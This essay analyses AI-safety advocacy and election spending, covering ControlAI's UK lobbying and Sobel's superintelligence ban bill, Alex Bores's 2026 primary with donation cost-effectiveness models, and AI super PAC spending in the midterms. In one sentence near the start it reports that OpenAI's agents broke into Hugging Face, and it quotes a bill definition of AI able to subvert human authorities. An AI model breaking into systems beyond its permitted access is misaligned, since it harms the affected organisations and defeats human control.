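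On 8 September Sobel introduced a full bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Because a developer might not discover that a system can do this until after building it, the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

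Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, published a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI doesn't seem to have lost much support at Westminster by asking politicians for a ban, when the statement had asked only for regulation. But the subject had become easier to take seriously after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

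The government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. This matters more than the number of signatures, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. AI companies and their allies had concentrated on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry side from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

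By early December 2026 Britain had no frontier AI law, and the government had not introduced a bill for one. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, listed ten gaps, including the lack of a duty to report incidents, a legal right for officials to examine models, and a power to stop companies from deploying them. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI was scheduled for 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake, a Welsh MP, is one of ControlAI's signatories.

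The government has taken a smaller step. It rejected "kill switch" amendments in the House of Lords similar to Sobel's, but in October it proposed its own clause for the same cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. The powers would cover developers whose models energy companies or data centres rely on. Smith objected that Parliament would have barely a day to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose makers might delay releasing them there. If the clause becomes law and ministers use it, it could have more effect than a signed statement.

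Burnham's position changed sharply. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement on human control of AI during Britain's 2027 leadership of the G20, a group of large economies. The announcement did not include a frontier AI bill.

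ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but under Burnham's predecessor. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites a commentator who thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham's attention. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. This makes it hard to give ControlAI much credit for his change of mind. It may deserve more credit for the bill and the letter, because when the incidents came, Parliament already had a group of members who understood the issue and a draft bill for them to introduce. Carter's study gave Nunn a similar head start in 1991.

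The supporters also disagree about what they want. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI, along with guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. That investment could make Britain less dependent on foreign companies, but it could also add another competitor to the race she wants to stop.

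### The Center for AI Policy in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had asked the US Congress for a strong safety law before ControlAI began work there. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most dangerous AI systems to get a federal licence. CAIP also hired lobbyists who had worked for three Republican members of the House, a Senate Democratic committee and a rules committee, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

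In 2025 CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for money. He claimed that CAIP had been doing extremely important work well, but that its usual donors had stopped funding it and it would have to close within 30 days. CAIP closed, partly because of its own hiring mistakes and donors' preference for research over advocacy. Congress never passed its model bill.

CAIP failed to get binding rules on frontier AI through Congress, as did everyone else who tried in those years. The value of the relationships it built with congressional offices is harder to judge. Green-Lowe warned that losing them would make it harder for later advocates to make progress. That now looks too pessimistic, at least about getting meetings. After CAIP closed, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in about nine months up to May 2026, using the equivalent of 1.2 full-time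 staff.

An aide may not have much time to follow up on a meeting. Suppose an aide works 3,000 hours a year, divided equally among six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 competing proposals per topic. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal. A briefing can get a proposal more than its hour, but a company that opposes the proposal can also use a briefing to get more of the aide's time.

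Congress now has a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place. The House and Senate versions were still in committee in November, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). ControlAI has said it works with legislators abroad on similar bans, but Sanders credited scientists with developing this one. Given his views on large companies, he might well have introduced it without ControlAI's involvement.

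| Stage | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | More than 160 by ControlAI, to May 2026 | 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices by ControlAI, to May 2026 |
| Public statement | 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster | No comparable count |
| Bill | Superintelligence ban introduced September 2026 | Superintelligence ban introduced September 2026 |
| Law | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
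| Effect on the risk | None from a law | None from a law |

Even a British law might have little effect on the risk. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and a company that wanted to build a banned system could do so elsewhere. A British ban would be useful mainly in helping to bring about an international one, which Sobel's bill would require the government to seek.

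### What researchers have found about lobbying

Political scientists have tested some of these stages with experiments. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly sent each legislator a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank, then recorded who clicked the links or signed up for an online event. Stories did about as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. This finding is useful for writing a first email, but clicking a link does not commit a legislator to anything.

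Donors get meetings with members of Congress and their senior aides more easily. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. These people had all given money to campaigns, but only some of the offices, chosen at random, learned this. Those offices made the member of Congress or a senior aide available three to four times as often as the others. The experiment measured access, not votes, so it doesn't show that donors get the policies they want. It suggests that ControlAI's cold emails would get better access in Washington if they came from donors. Such emails may work better in Britain partly because British candidates need far less money.

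Access may not lead to influence. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators about particular bills. The lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the bills. State legislatures are small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. They were less likely to miss an effect as large as a 48.5 percent signing rate might suggest.

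Pressure from voters has worked better in at least one test. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill against bullying in schools. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A phone call takes more effort than an email, and few politicians wanted to be seen opposing a bill against bullying.

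Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) offer a way to reconcile the null results with the sums that companies spend on lobbyists. They argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that a small office can't do. An experiment that sends lobbyists to legislators at random would miss much of this benefit. ControlAI's work with Sobel fits the theory well, since he supplied the parliamentary time and ControlAI supplied the text. On this view, the 160 meetings were useful mainly for finding the few members willing to do as much as Sobel did.

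The largest of these studies, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), is also the most discouraging for anyone who wants a new law. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues picked 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60 percent of them, though when it did change, the change was usually large. The side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together. Defending existing policy was a much greater advantage, since opponents of change need to stop a bill only once.

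These results give advocates of AI laws some reason to keep going after a few years without success, since a long wait followed by a large change is fairly normal. But even an excellent campaign can have less than an even chance of any result within four years. The odds are probably worse for a new issue, because Baumgartner and his colleagues chose issues that already had lobbyists' attention.

### Persuading politicians or replacing them

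The commenter who criticised *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* preferred a 10 percent chance of persuading an ordinary president to accept a treaty against superintelligence (plan A) to a 1 percent chance of electing a president who already agrees (plan B). The commenter imagined two ordinary candidates with equal chances of winning, but those chances don't affect the result because plan A is equally likely to succeed with either of them.

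Plan A is ten times as likely as plan B to produce a treaty, but only because the comparison assumes that plan B has no effect when its candidate loses. Kuperman hoped that media coverage of a losing campaign would also help. If that coverage has a chance *x* of persuading the ordinary president who wins instead, plan B's total chance of a treaty is 1 percent plus 99 percent of *x*. This equals plan A's 10 percent when *x* is about 9.1 percent, so a losing campaign would have to be almost as persuasive as a whole programme of lobbying for plan B to match plan A.

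That is a lot to expect from a losing candidate. But Kuperman also denied that plan A would have a 10 percent chance without such a campaign. If lobbying alone had only a 0.5 percent chance, plan B would be twice as good even if its coverage persuaded nobody. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how often politicians change their minds when their seats aren't threatened.

Burnham took office with other priorities but changed course within five months, after an attack and a warning from his own officials. His case is some evidence that shocking events can be enough to change a politician's priorities, which Kuperman had doubted. But President Trump had seen many of the same incidents and still told the United Nations in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". An estimate of 10 percent for any ordinary president leaves out the large differences between politicians.

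The example also treats a president's acceptance as if it were a treaty. A committed president is more likely to persist than an ordinary one who agrees under pressure and may lose interest. If the ordinary president followed through a tenth of the time, plan A's 10 percent would shrink to 1 percent and the plans would be equal. This assumes that the committed president always succeeds, but either president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and other countries to sign it. An outsider with few friends in Congress might find that harder than an ordinary president.

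Both plans can be pursued at once, but they compete for money. If the chances rise in proportion to spending, dividing the budget equally gives plan A a 5 percent chance and plan B half a percent, for a total of about 5.5 percent, compared with 10 percent if everything goes to plan A. Dividing it makes sense only if lobbying has sharply diminishing returns. If half the budget were enough for a 9.8 percent chance of persuasion, spending the rest on plan B would raise the total to about 10.3 percent.

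Briefing lawmakers and backing candidates can also help or harm each other. A politician may listen more carefully to a group that can threaten to support an opponent, but may also refuse to meet people who have just tried to end their career. Flynn's supporters took that risk with Salinas.

The 1 percent figure is for a presidential candidate with almost no chance. In a race for a seat in Congress, an ally might have a 30 or 40 percent chance, which makes replacing a politician look much more practical. However, a new member of the House has one vote in 435 and would still have to persuade the others.

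## Alex Bores's run for Congress in 2026

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the election. In *Coming around to political donations*, the donor who drew lessons from Carrick Flynn's defeat recalls reading AI safety researcher Eric Neyman's cost-effectiveness analysis of donating to Bores.

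Neyman published his analysis on the day Bores announced. He estimated how much it would cost to raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and how much a Bores victory would reduce existential risk. Few political fundraisers publish estimates like these, so the race is a useful test.

### The price of a percentage point

Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance. The favourite was Micah Lasher, a state legislator who had worked for Governor Hochul and for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Neyman estimated the effect of a donation in four steps:

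1. An extra 1,000 votes would change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000. Suppose the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so that it has a 1 in 30 chance of being under one point. With three candidates, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of being the one who loses. That makes 1 in 90, or 1.1 percent. A more detailed simulation gave 1.45 percent. Neyman expected about 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes was slightly more than one point, and he settled on 1.6 percent.
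2. He assumed that $300 of advertising would win one extra vote. At that price, $300,000 buys 1,000 votes and raises the chance of winning by 1.6 points, which is about $190,000 per point.
3. Early money is worth more, because a candidate who raises a lot quickly finds it easier to win endorsements and may discourage rivals from running. Neyman multiplied the value of a launch-day donation by 2.5 and of later donations in 2025 by 2. This cut the price to about $75,000 and $95,000 per point.
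4. If Bores raised more, the AI industry's super PAC might spend more against him. Neyman reduced the value of a donation by 10 percent to allow for this, which brought the final estimates to about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 later.

He thought there was a 50 percent chance that the true launch-day price was between $40,000 and $170,000. He set the $300 at three times his $100 figure for an ordinary primary because the district is rich and advertising in New York is expensive. He admitted that he had no good source for the $100.

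A donor could give $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The campaign could not spend the general-election money before the primary and had to return it if Bores lost, but it still counted towards his fundraising total. By Neyman's forecast, a donor who gave the full $7,000 had an 80 percent chance of getting half of it back after it had already helped the campaign.

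### What the seat would be worth

Neyman then estimated how much Bores's election would reduce existential risk. He thought the risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made generally unwise ones. He attributed 10 percent of the government's influence to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might do as much good outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary:

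5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points.

At $85,000 per point, 100 points would cost $8.5 million. Neyman used this figure for comparison and denied that a gift of that size would make Bores win. Dividing $8.5 million by two basis points gives $4.25 million per basis point.

A reader who did roughly the same calculation compared the result with two benchmarks: $100 million per basis point, a bar the reader had seen for a good bet, and $3.5 billion, a rough figure for how much it would be worth paying. Bores looked about 24 times better than the first and more than 800 times better than the second. The estimated cost per basis point for Bores is also hundreds of times lower than the $1.5 billion estimated above for the search for large asteroids. However, all four of Neyman's numbers are personal judgments, whereas astronomers can count asteroids.

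The 2 percent figure is the easiest to question. Bores would be one of 435 House members, so an equal share of the House's influence would be 0.23 percent. Neyman expected him to have more influence than average because he might be the only member who made AI safety a priority and understood it well. He might, for instance, get $1 billion for AI safety into a spending bill. With only an equal share, his election would reduce the risk by 0.23 basis points and the cost would rise to about $37 million per basis point, which is still better than the first benchmark.

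The doubling is also generous. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, a 4 percent chance of becoming a senator, 4 percent of joining the cabinet, 2 percent of becoming governor and 0.2 percent of becoming president. These add up to about 10 percent, so if higher office were the only other way he could reduce the risk, those jobs would on average have to reduce it ten times as much as his House seat to justify the doubling. This is believable for a cabinet secretary in charge of AI policy but much less so for a governor.

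In some of his posts, Bores called AI safety the pro-innovation position and welcomed public money for a new AI laboratory. One reader feared that he might resist a ban on frontier AI that an average Democrat would accept. Someone who thinks only a ban will prevent extinction could therefore see electing him as harmful.

### Checking the model

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, rebuilt the first half of the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. He went through its seven inputs:

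| Input | Neyman's value | Dickens's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an extra vote | $300 | Reasonable but very uncertain |
| Turnout | 90,000 | Reasonable, and in line with the last three primaries |
| Winning margin | Equally likely from 0 to 30 points | Reasonable |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | Two-thirds | Reasonable |
| Chance that he is the loser of a close race | One-half | Reasonable |
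| Discount for opponents' response | 10% | Seems too low, but no evidence for another figure |
| Multiplier for early money | 2 | Reasonable, with a likely range of 1.33 to 3 |

The cost of a vote mattered most, and Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi had estimated $145 per vote from congressional elections between 1990 and 2000, but those were general elections. In Alan Gerber's experiments, campaign mail had produced one extra vote for every 12 households, which Dickens thought implausibly cheap. He kept the $300 figure but used a range whose upper end was ten times its lower end. Turnout was also uncertain, since only 45,000 people had voted in the 2018 primary and 17,000 in 2016. If it fell back to 45,000, an extra 1,000 votes would be twice as likely to decide the race.

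Dickens's model gave a 50% chance that the cost per point was between $36,000 and $380,000. Dickens calculated that Neyman's range for a donation made after launch day was $49,000 to $210,000. If a victory is worth two basis points, Dickens's range becomes $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point, and even the top of that range is well below the $100 million benchmark. The case for donating therefore depended more on the two-basis-point figure than on the cost per point, and Dickens left that part of the calculation for later.

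### What money bought later in the race

*Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman, 2026) revised the estimate two months before the primary. Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 percent, but he thought a $3,500 donation would now win about five votes, compared with twelve in his original model before the bonus for early money. The donation would raise Bores's chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points, at a cost of almost $350,000 per point, about four times the cost on launch day.

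Three changes account for the increase. Donations no longer brought the launch-day bonus, which made them 2.5 times less valuable. Bores and outside groups had raised more than Neyman expected, and Neyman had become slightly more doubtful about how much campaign spending achieves, which together reduced the value of donations by another factor of about 2.5. But the race looked closer, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. Multiplying $85,000 by 2.5 twice and dividing by 1.5 gives $354,000. The first version of Neyman's post called the new estimate slightly larger than the old one. A reader noticed that it was much smaller, and Neyman corrected the explanation.

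Tom Smith, who canvassed for Bores, offered another model in *Gears for political races*, posted shortly before the primary. He reported that about 2 percent of primaries for open seats come down to 100 votes or fewer. In Neyman's simplest model, the chance of a margin that small in the 12th district is about 0.4 percent. Neyman's estimate may therefore be too low, although Smith's figure also covers primaries with fewer voters, in which 100 votes are a larger share.

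Smith thought that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A good canvasser could win a third of a vote per hour and a poor one a tenth, so gaining a point would take between 750 and 2,500 hours of canvassing. He estimated that a $3,500 donation was worth about 25 votes on launch day and four by the time he wrote, near the end of the campaign. At that later rate, a point would cost roughly $220,000.

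The canvassing figures come mainly from volunteers' reports of their own conversations. Volunteers typically claimed about one vote per hour, and Smith reduced this to allow for optimism and for voters who were just being polite. Smith's figure for a good canvasser is consistent with the older trials that found one extra vote for every 14 people reached, if a canvasser has about five proper conversations an hour. But those trials measured whether people voted, and Smith's volunteers were also trying to change whom they voted for.

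Smith argued that the returns to canvassing and donations hardly diminish. This holds for modest amounts of canvassing, because the district has about a thousand blocks and new volunteers can go to corners where nobody has canvassed. But his own numbers contradict it for donations. Removing Neyman's launch-day bonus reduces 25 votes to ten, so the bonus doesn't explain the further fall to four, which suggests that money became less effective as more of it entered the race.

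### The result

Lasher beat Bores by about 39 percent of the vote to 35, with 87 percent counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

Outside groups had spent heavily by then. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made Bores its main target in November. Its network spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to support him. Over $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which the AI company Anthropic funded indirectly. The cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen provided another $3.3 million through You Can Push Back, and Dream NYC spent $2.5 million. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million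 to support Lasher.

Published totals vary, mostly because spending rose so quickly. The earliest figures below come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, those for early June from its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and those for 17 June from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
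|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged by Larsen |
| After the primary | Over $8 million | Over $19 million |

Most of the money for Bores arrived in the last three weeks. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million by 10 June, according to a filing with the federal election regulator (FEC, 2026), so it spent more than $9 million in the final fortnight. Some people also quoted pledges as if they were spending. Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that Leading the Future had pledged at least $10 million against him. Canvassers told voters that the group was spending that much, but its reported total was just over $8 million.

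Direct contributions to Bores's campaign came largely from outside the district. City & State (2026) found in February that only 16 percent of donations came from Manhattan, and linked the pattern to his contacts in technology and effective altruism. Flynn had also depended on distant donors, but Bores was already an elected legislator and won nearly twice Flynn's share of the vote.

### Why $19 million did not buy the seat

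At $85,000 per point, $19 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 224 percentage points. He started at 20 percent, so he could gain at most 80 points. Similarly, at $300 per vote, the money would have added more than 63,000 votes, twice as many as he would have received in total if turnout was 90,000.

Neyman had estimated the value of a little more money early in the race, so his estimate can't be multiplied to find the value of $19 million at the end. Late money can't influence endorsements that unions made months earlier. A voter who has seen an advertisement ten times is unlikely to change their mind on the eleventh, and the people who are easiest to persuade tend to be won over first. Neyman had also guessed that super PAC spending was only about a quarter as effective as early contributions. That alone would reduce 224 points to 56, which is still far too many.

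Opponents' money probably explains much of the rest. The $8 million against Bores and Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher come to at least $18 million, almost as much as outside groups spent for Bores. If a dollar had the same effect on either side, the net effect would have been the same as spending about $1 million for Bores. He might still have lost a lot of votes if his outside supporters had spent nothing, but the combined effect of both sides' spending could have been close to zero.

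According to Transformer, independent polling in April had Bores nine points behind, and all the latest polls in May put the gap at four points or less. Outside groups then spent more than $13 million supporting him in June, and he lost by four points. The spending may have prevented a worse defeat, since Leading the Future, which opposed him, roughly doubled its total over the same weeks, but it clearly did not produce the surge that the launch-day price would imply.

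New York City had seen something similar a year earlier. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) reported that super PACs spent $46 million on the city's 2025 primaries and mostly failed in the competitive races where they spent heavily. But wins and losses are a crude measure of the money's effect, because a candidate can gain thousands of votes from a super PAC's spending and still lose.

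### What one defeat can test

The defeat alone is very weak evidence against Neyman's forecast. A candidate with a 20 percent chance loses 80 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 90 percent of the time, so a loss favours the lower estimate by odds of only nine to eight. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to check whether candidates given a 20 percent chance win about a fifth of the time.

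Researchers can't directly test the price of $85,000 per point, because nobody can run the same election with and without the money. They can test parts of the model separately, for example by sending advertisements to randomly chosen voters to measure what an extra vote costs.

With 90,000 voters, a four-point gap is about 3,600 votes, so an individual donation worth five or even 25 votes did not change who won. Neyman's model had implied only a 1.6 percent chance that 1,000 extra votes would change the result. Smith had predicted that donors would feel cheated if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, although their donations would also have made no difference if he had won comfortably.

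The forecast's bonus for early money, which assumed that a strong start would attract endorsements and deter rivals, looks weaker after the race. Bores raised $1.2 million at his launch, far more than the $683,000 that one of his opponents had raised on his first day. Nadler and Hochul still endorsed Lasher, and Schlossberg and the lawyer George Conway still joined the race. They might have done so whatever Bores raised, and other endorsements may have depended on the money. Without the bonus, the model's price would have been about $208,000 per point from launch day.

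Neyman also underestimated how much the industry's super PAC would spend. He expected it to spend about $2 million if extra fundraising drew it into the race, but it spent four times as much. Dickens had been right to suspect that the 10 percent discount was too small.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

When Leading the Future entered the race in November, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning. The day before the primary they gave him 31 percent, and some of his supporters credit the group's attacks for the rise. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat.

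Part of Bores's rise in the Kalshi odds came from the decline of other candidates. In November, traders gave all the candidates other than Bores and Lasher a combined 29 percent chance of winning, but by the eve of the primary that had fallen to 1 percent. If the 29 points had been divided between Bores and Lasher in proportion to their November odds, Bores would have risen to only 14 percent. Traders' improved view of him accounts for the other 17 points, but that improvement could reflect his own campaigning or the money spent on his side as well as the attacks.

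The early market was also thin. Bores's price jumped from 8 percent to 44 percent after his launch, then fell to 6 percent by the following day. In November a reader used the price of about 10 percent and the $1.2 million Bores had raised to estimate a cost of $120,000 per point. That is close to Neyman's figure, but it assumes that Bores would have had no chance without the donations. If the $19 million had caused the whole rise to 31 percent, each point would have cost about $900,000.

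The early polls are no clearer. In March, a poll for the pro-safety group Public First Action had Bores leading with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's poll had him at 11 percent and Lasher, the eventual winner, at 6 percent. Each group had a reason to publish numbers that helped its side.

Some evidence predates the big spending on his side. According to The Verge (2026), Bores had become a front-runner although his campaign bought its first advertising only on 11 May. Neyman had expected him to say little about AI because few voters cared about it. The attacks gave him a reason to talk about it constantly and brought him national coverage, which Neyman thought had raised his chances.

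Smith's canvassers saw the attacks both hurt and help Bores. One voter was reluctant to support him because of advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works with immigration enforcement, and needed a ten-minute conversation to reconsider. Others decided to vote for him within 30 seconds of hearing that a major Trump donor was paying for the attacks. The advertisements probably lost Bores votes among people who saw them and heard nothing else. But their overall effect, including the publicity and money they attracted in his defence, may well have been positive for him.

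Leading the Future's attacks on Bores were not necessarily a mistake, even if they narrowed his defeat. Neyman believed the group mainly wanted to frighten other politicians, and it could still point to the defeat to do that. Its public statement after the primary did not claim credit for the result. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's loss, but it may also have been avoiding a quarrel with the winner.

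### A winner who also wants AI rules

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "[I] won't be taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher had pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores.

Lasher's main commitments on AI included wage insurance and limits on government surveillance, which have little to do with extinction. Bores had proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for an emergency shutdown, and he made AI far more central to his campaign than Lasher did. The two would probably vote the same way on many AI bills, but Bores would be more likely to write one or call in favours to get it passed.

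The value of electing Bores is the difference between what he and Lasher would achieve. Neyman's figure of two basis points would be right only if Lasher did nothing useful about AI risk. The table shows the cost per basis point if Lasher would provide different shares of the same benefit. These shares are assumptions, since nobody has estimated them.

| Share of Bores's benefit that Lasher would provide | At the launch-day price | At the April price |
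|---|---|---|
| None | $4.25 million | $17.5 million |
| Half | $8.5 million | $35 million |
| 90 percent | $42.5 million | $175 million |

In April, Neyman thought a victory had become more valuable than he first estimated, partly because beating Leading the Future would reassure other legislators. A higher value would lower the figures in the second column. Without that adjustment, a donor in April who expected Lasher to do 90 percent as much good as Bores would have paid more than the $100 million benchmark. A donor in October with the same expectation could still have found the price attractive, if the estimate of two basis points was roughly right.

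## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of AI donors spent on congressional races across the country in 2026, and Bores's primary was their most expensive fight. Leading the Future, which opposed him, favours light federal rules for AI. Public First, which supported him through its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, favours stricter ones. Together they backed more than 60 candidates for Congress, so their record is a broader test of election money than his Manhattan race alone.

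### The donors and what they want

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Federal filings up to 29 October 2026 list $125.79 million in contributions to it, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. All other donors together gave less than 1 percent of the total.

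The network says it wants a single national framework for AI. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan for pre-emption, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the donors, has billions of dollars in AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Rules that delay or restrict those companies' products could cost it money.

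Leading the Future's advertisements often don't mention AI. The group copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs talked about whatever voters in a district cared about. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to investment in American technology. A candidate who wins with advertisements like these can't claim that voters endorsed the donors' views on AI.

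Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later. It wants frontier companies to disclose more about their models, supports limits on exports of advanced chips, and opposes pre-emption of state laws. Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

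Anthropic competes with OpenAI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing for the largest stock-market debut in history. Limits on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic (2026) also wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm, which could restrict its own products. Commercial interest and concern about safety can lead a company to support the same law, so the gifts are poor evidence of which matters more to it.

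### What Anthropic's gift could pay for

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections — despite what everyone thought*. The company disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the federal law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Many journalists had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements. In July Anthropic said that the ban covered both of its gifts and also applied to state and local elections. If Public First Action kept to these terms, none of the $13 million its network spent on Bores came from Anthropic's gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money.

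Tax law also limits nonprofits like Public First Action, which may support candidates only if this is not their primary activity. That usually means spending less than half their money on it. Anthropic's restricted gift may therefore help with elections indirectly, because a group that spends the $40 million on public education can spend almost $40 million from other donors on candidates and stay within the limit.

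The line between education and campaigning is also thin. One of the group's ads said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity.

Transformer suggested that the confusion helped Public First, because politicians who thought a very rich company backed it would be less afraid of Leading the Future. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the reports.

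### Winners and safe seats

Both networks claimed success after the election on 3 November. The totals in the first, third and fourth rows below come from NDTV Profit. The second row combines HR NEWS's summary of the Intercept's analysis of federal filings with a figure for primary spending from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
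|---|---|---|
| Total midterm spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Direct spending on races, to 26 October | About $24 million | About $35 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |

Leading the Future's final total should be between 41 and 43, depending on the two uncalled races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate seat in Mississippi. Public First's $63 million is more than twice its direct spending. The difference probably includes issue advertising like the Gottheimer spot and may include money passed to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener.

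Even a win rate of 85 percent depends mostly on which candidates a group backs. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, it could expect 42 winners even if its money changed nothing. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had an even chance, it could expect 8.5 winners and would have about a 31 percent chance of getting ten or more by luck alone. The real odds are unknown, but the choice of candidates and luck could easily explain the totals without the money.

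The networks sometimes even backed the same person. Both spent money supporting Kevin Hern, a Republican who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma.

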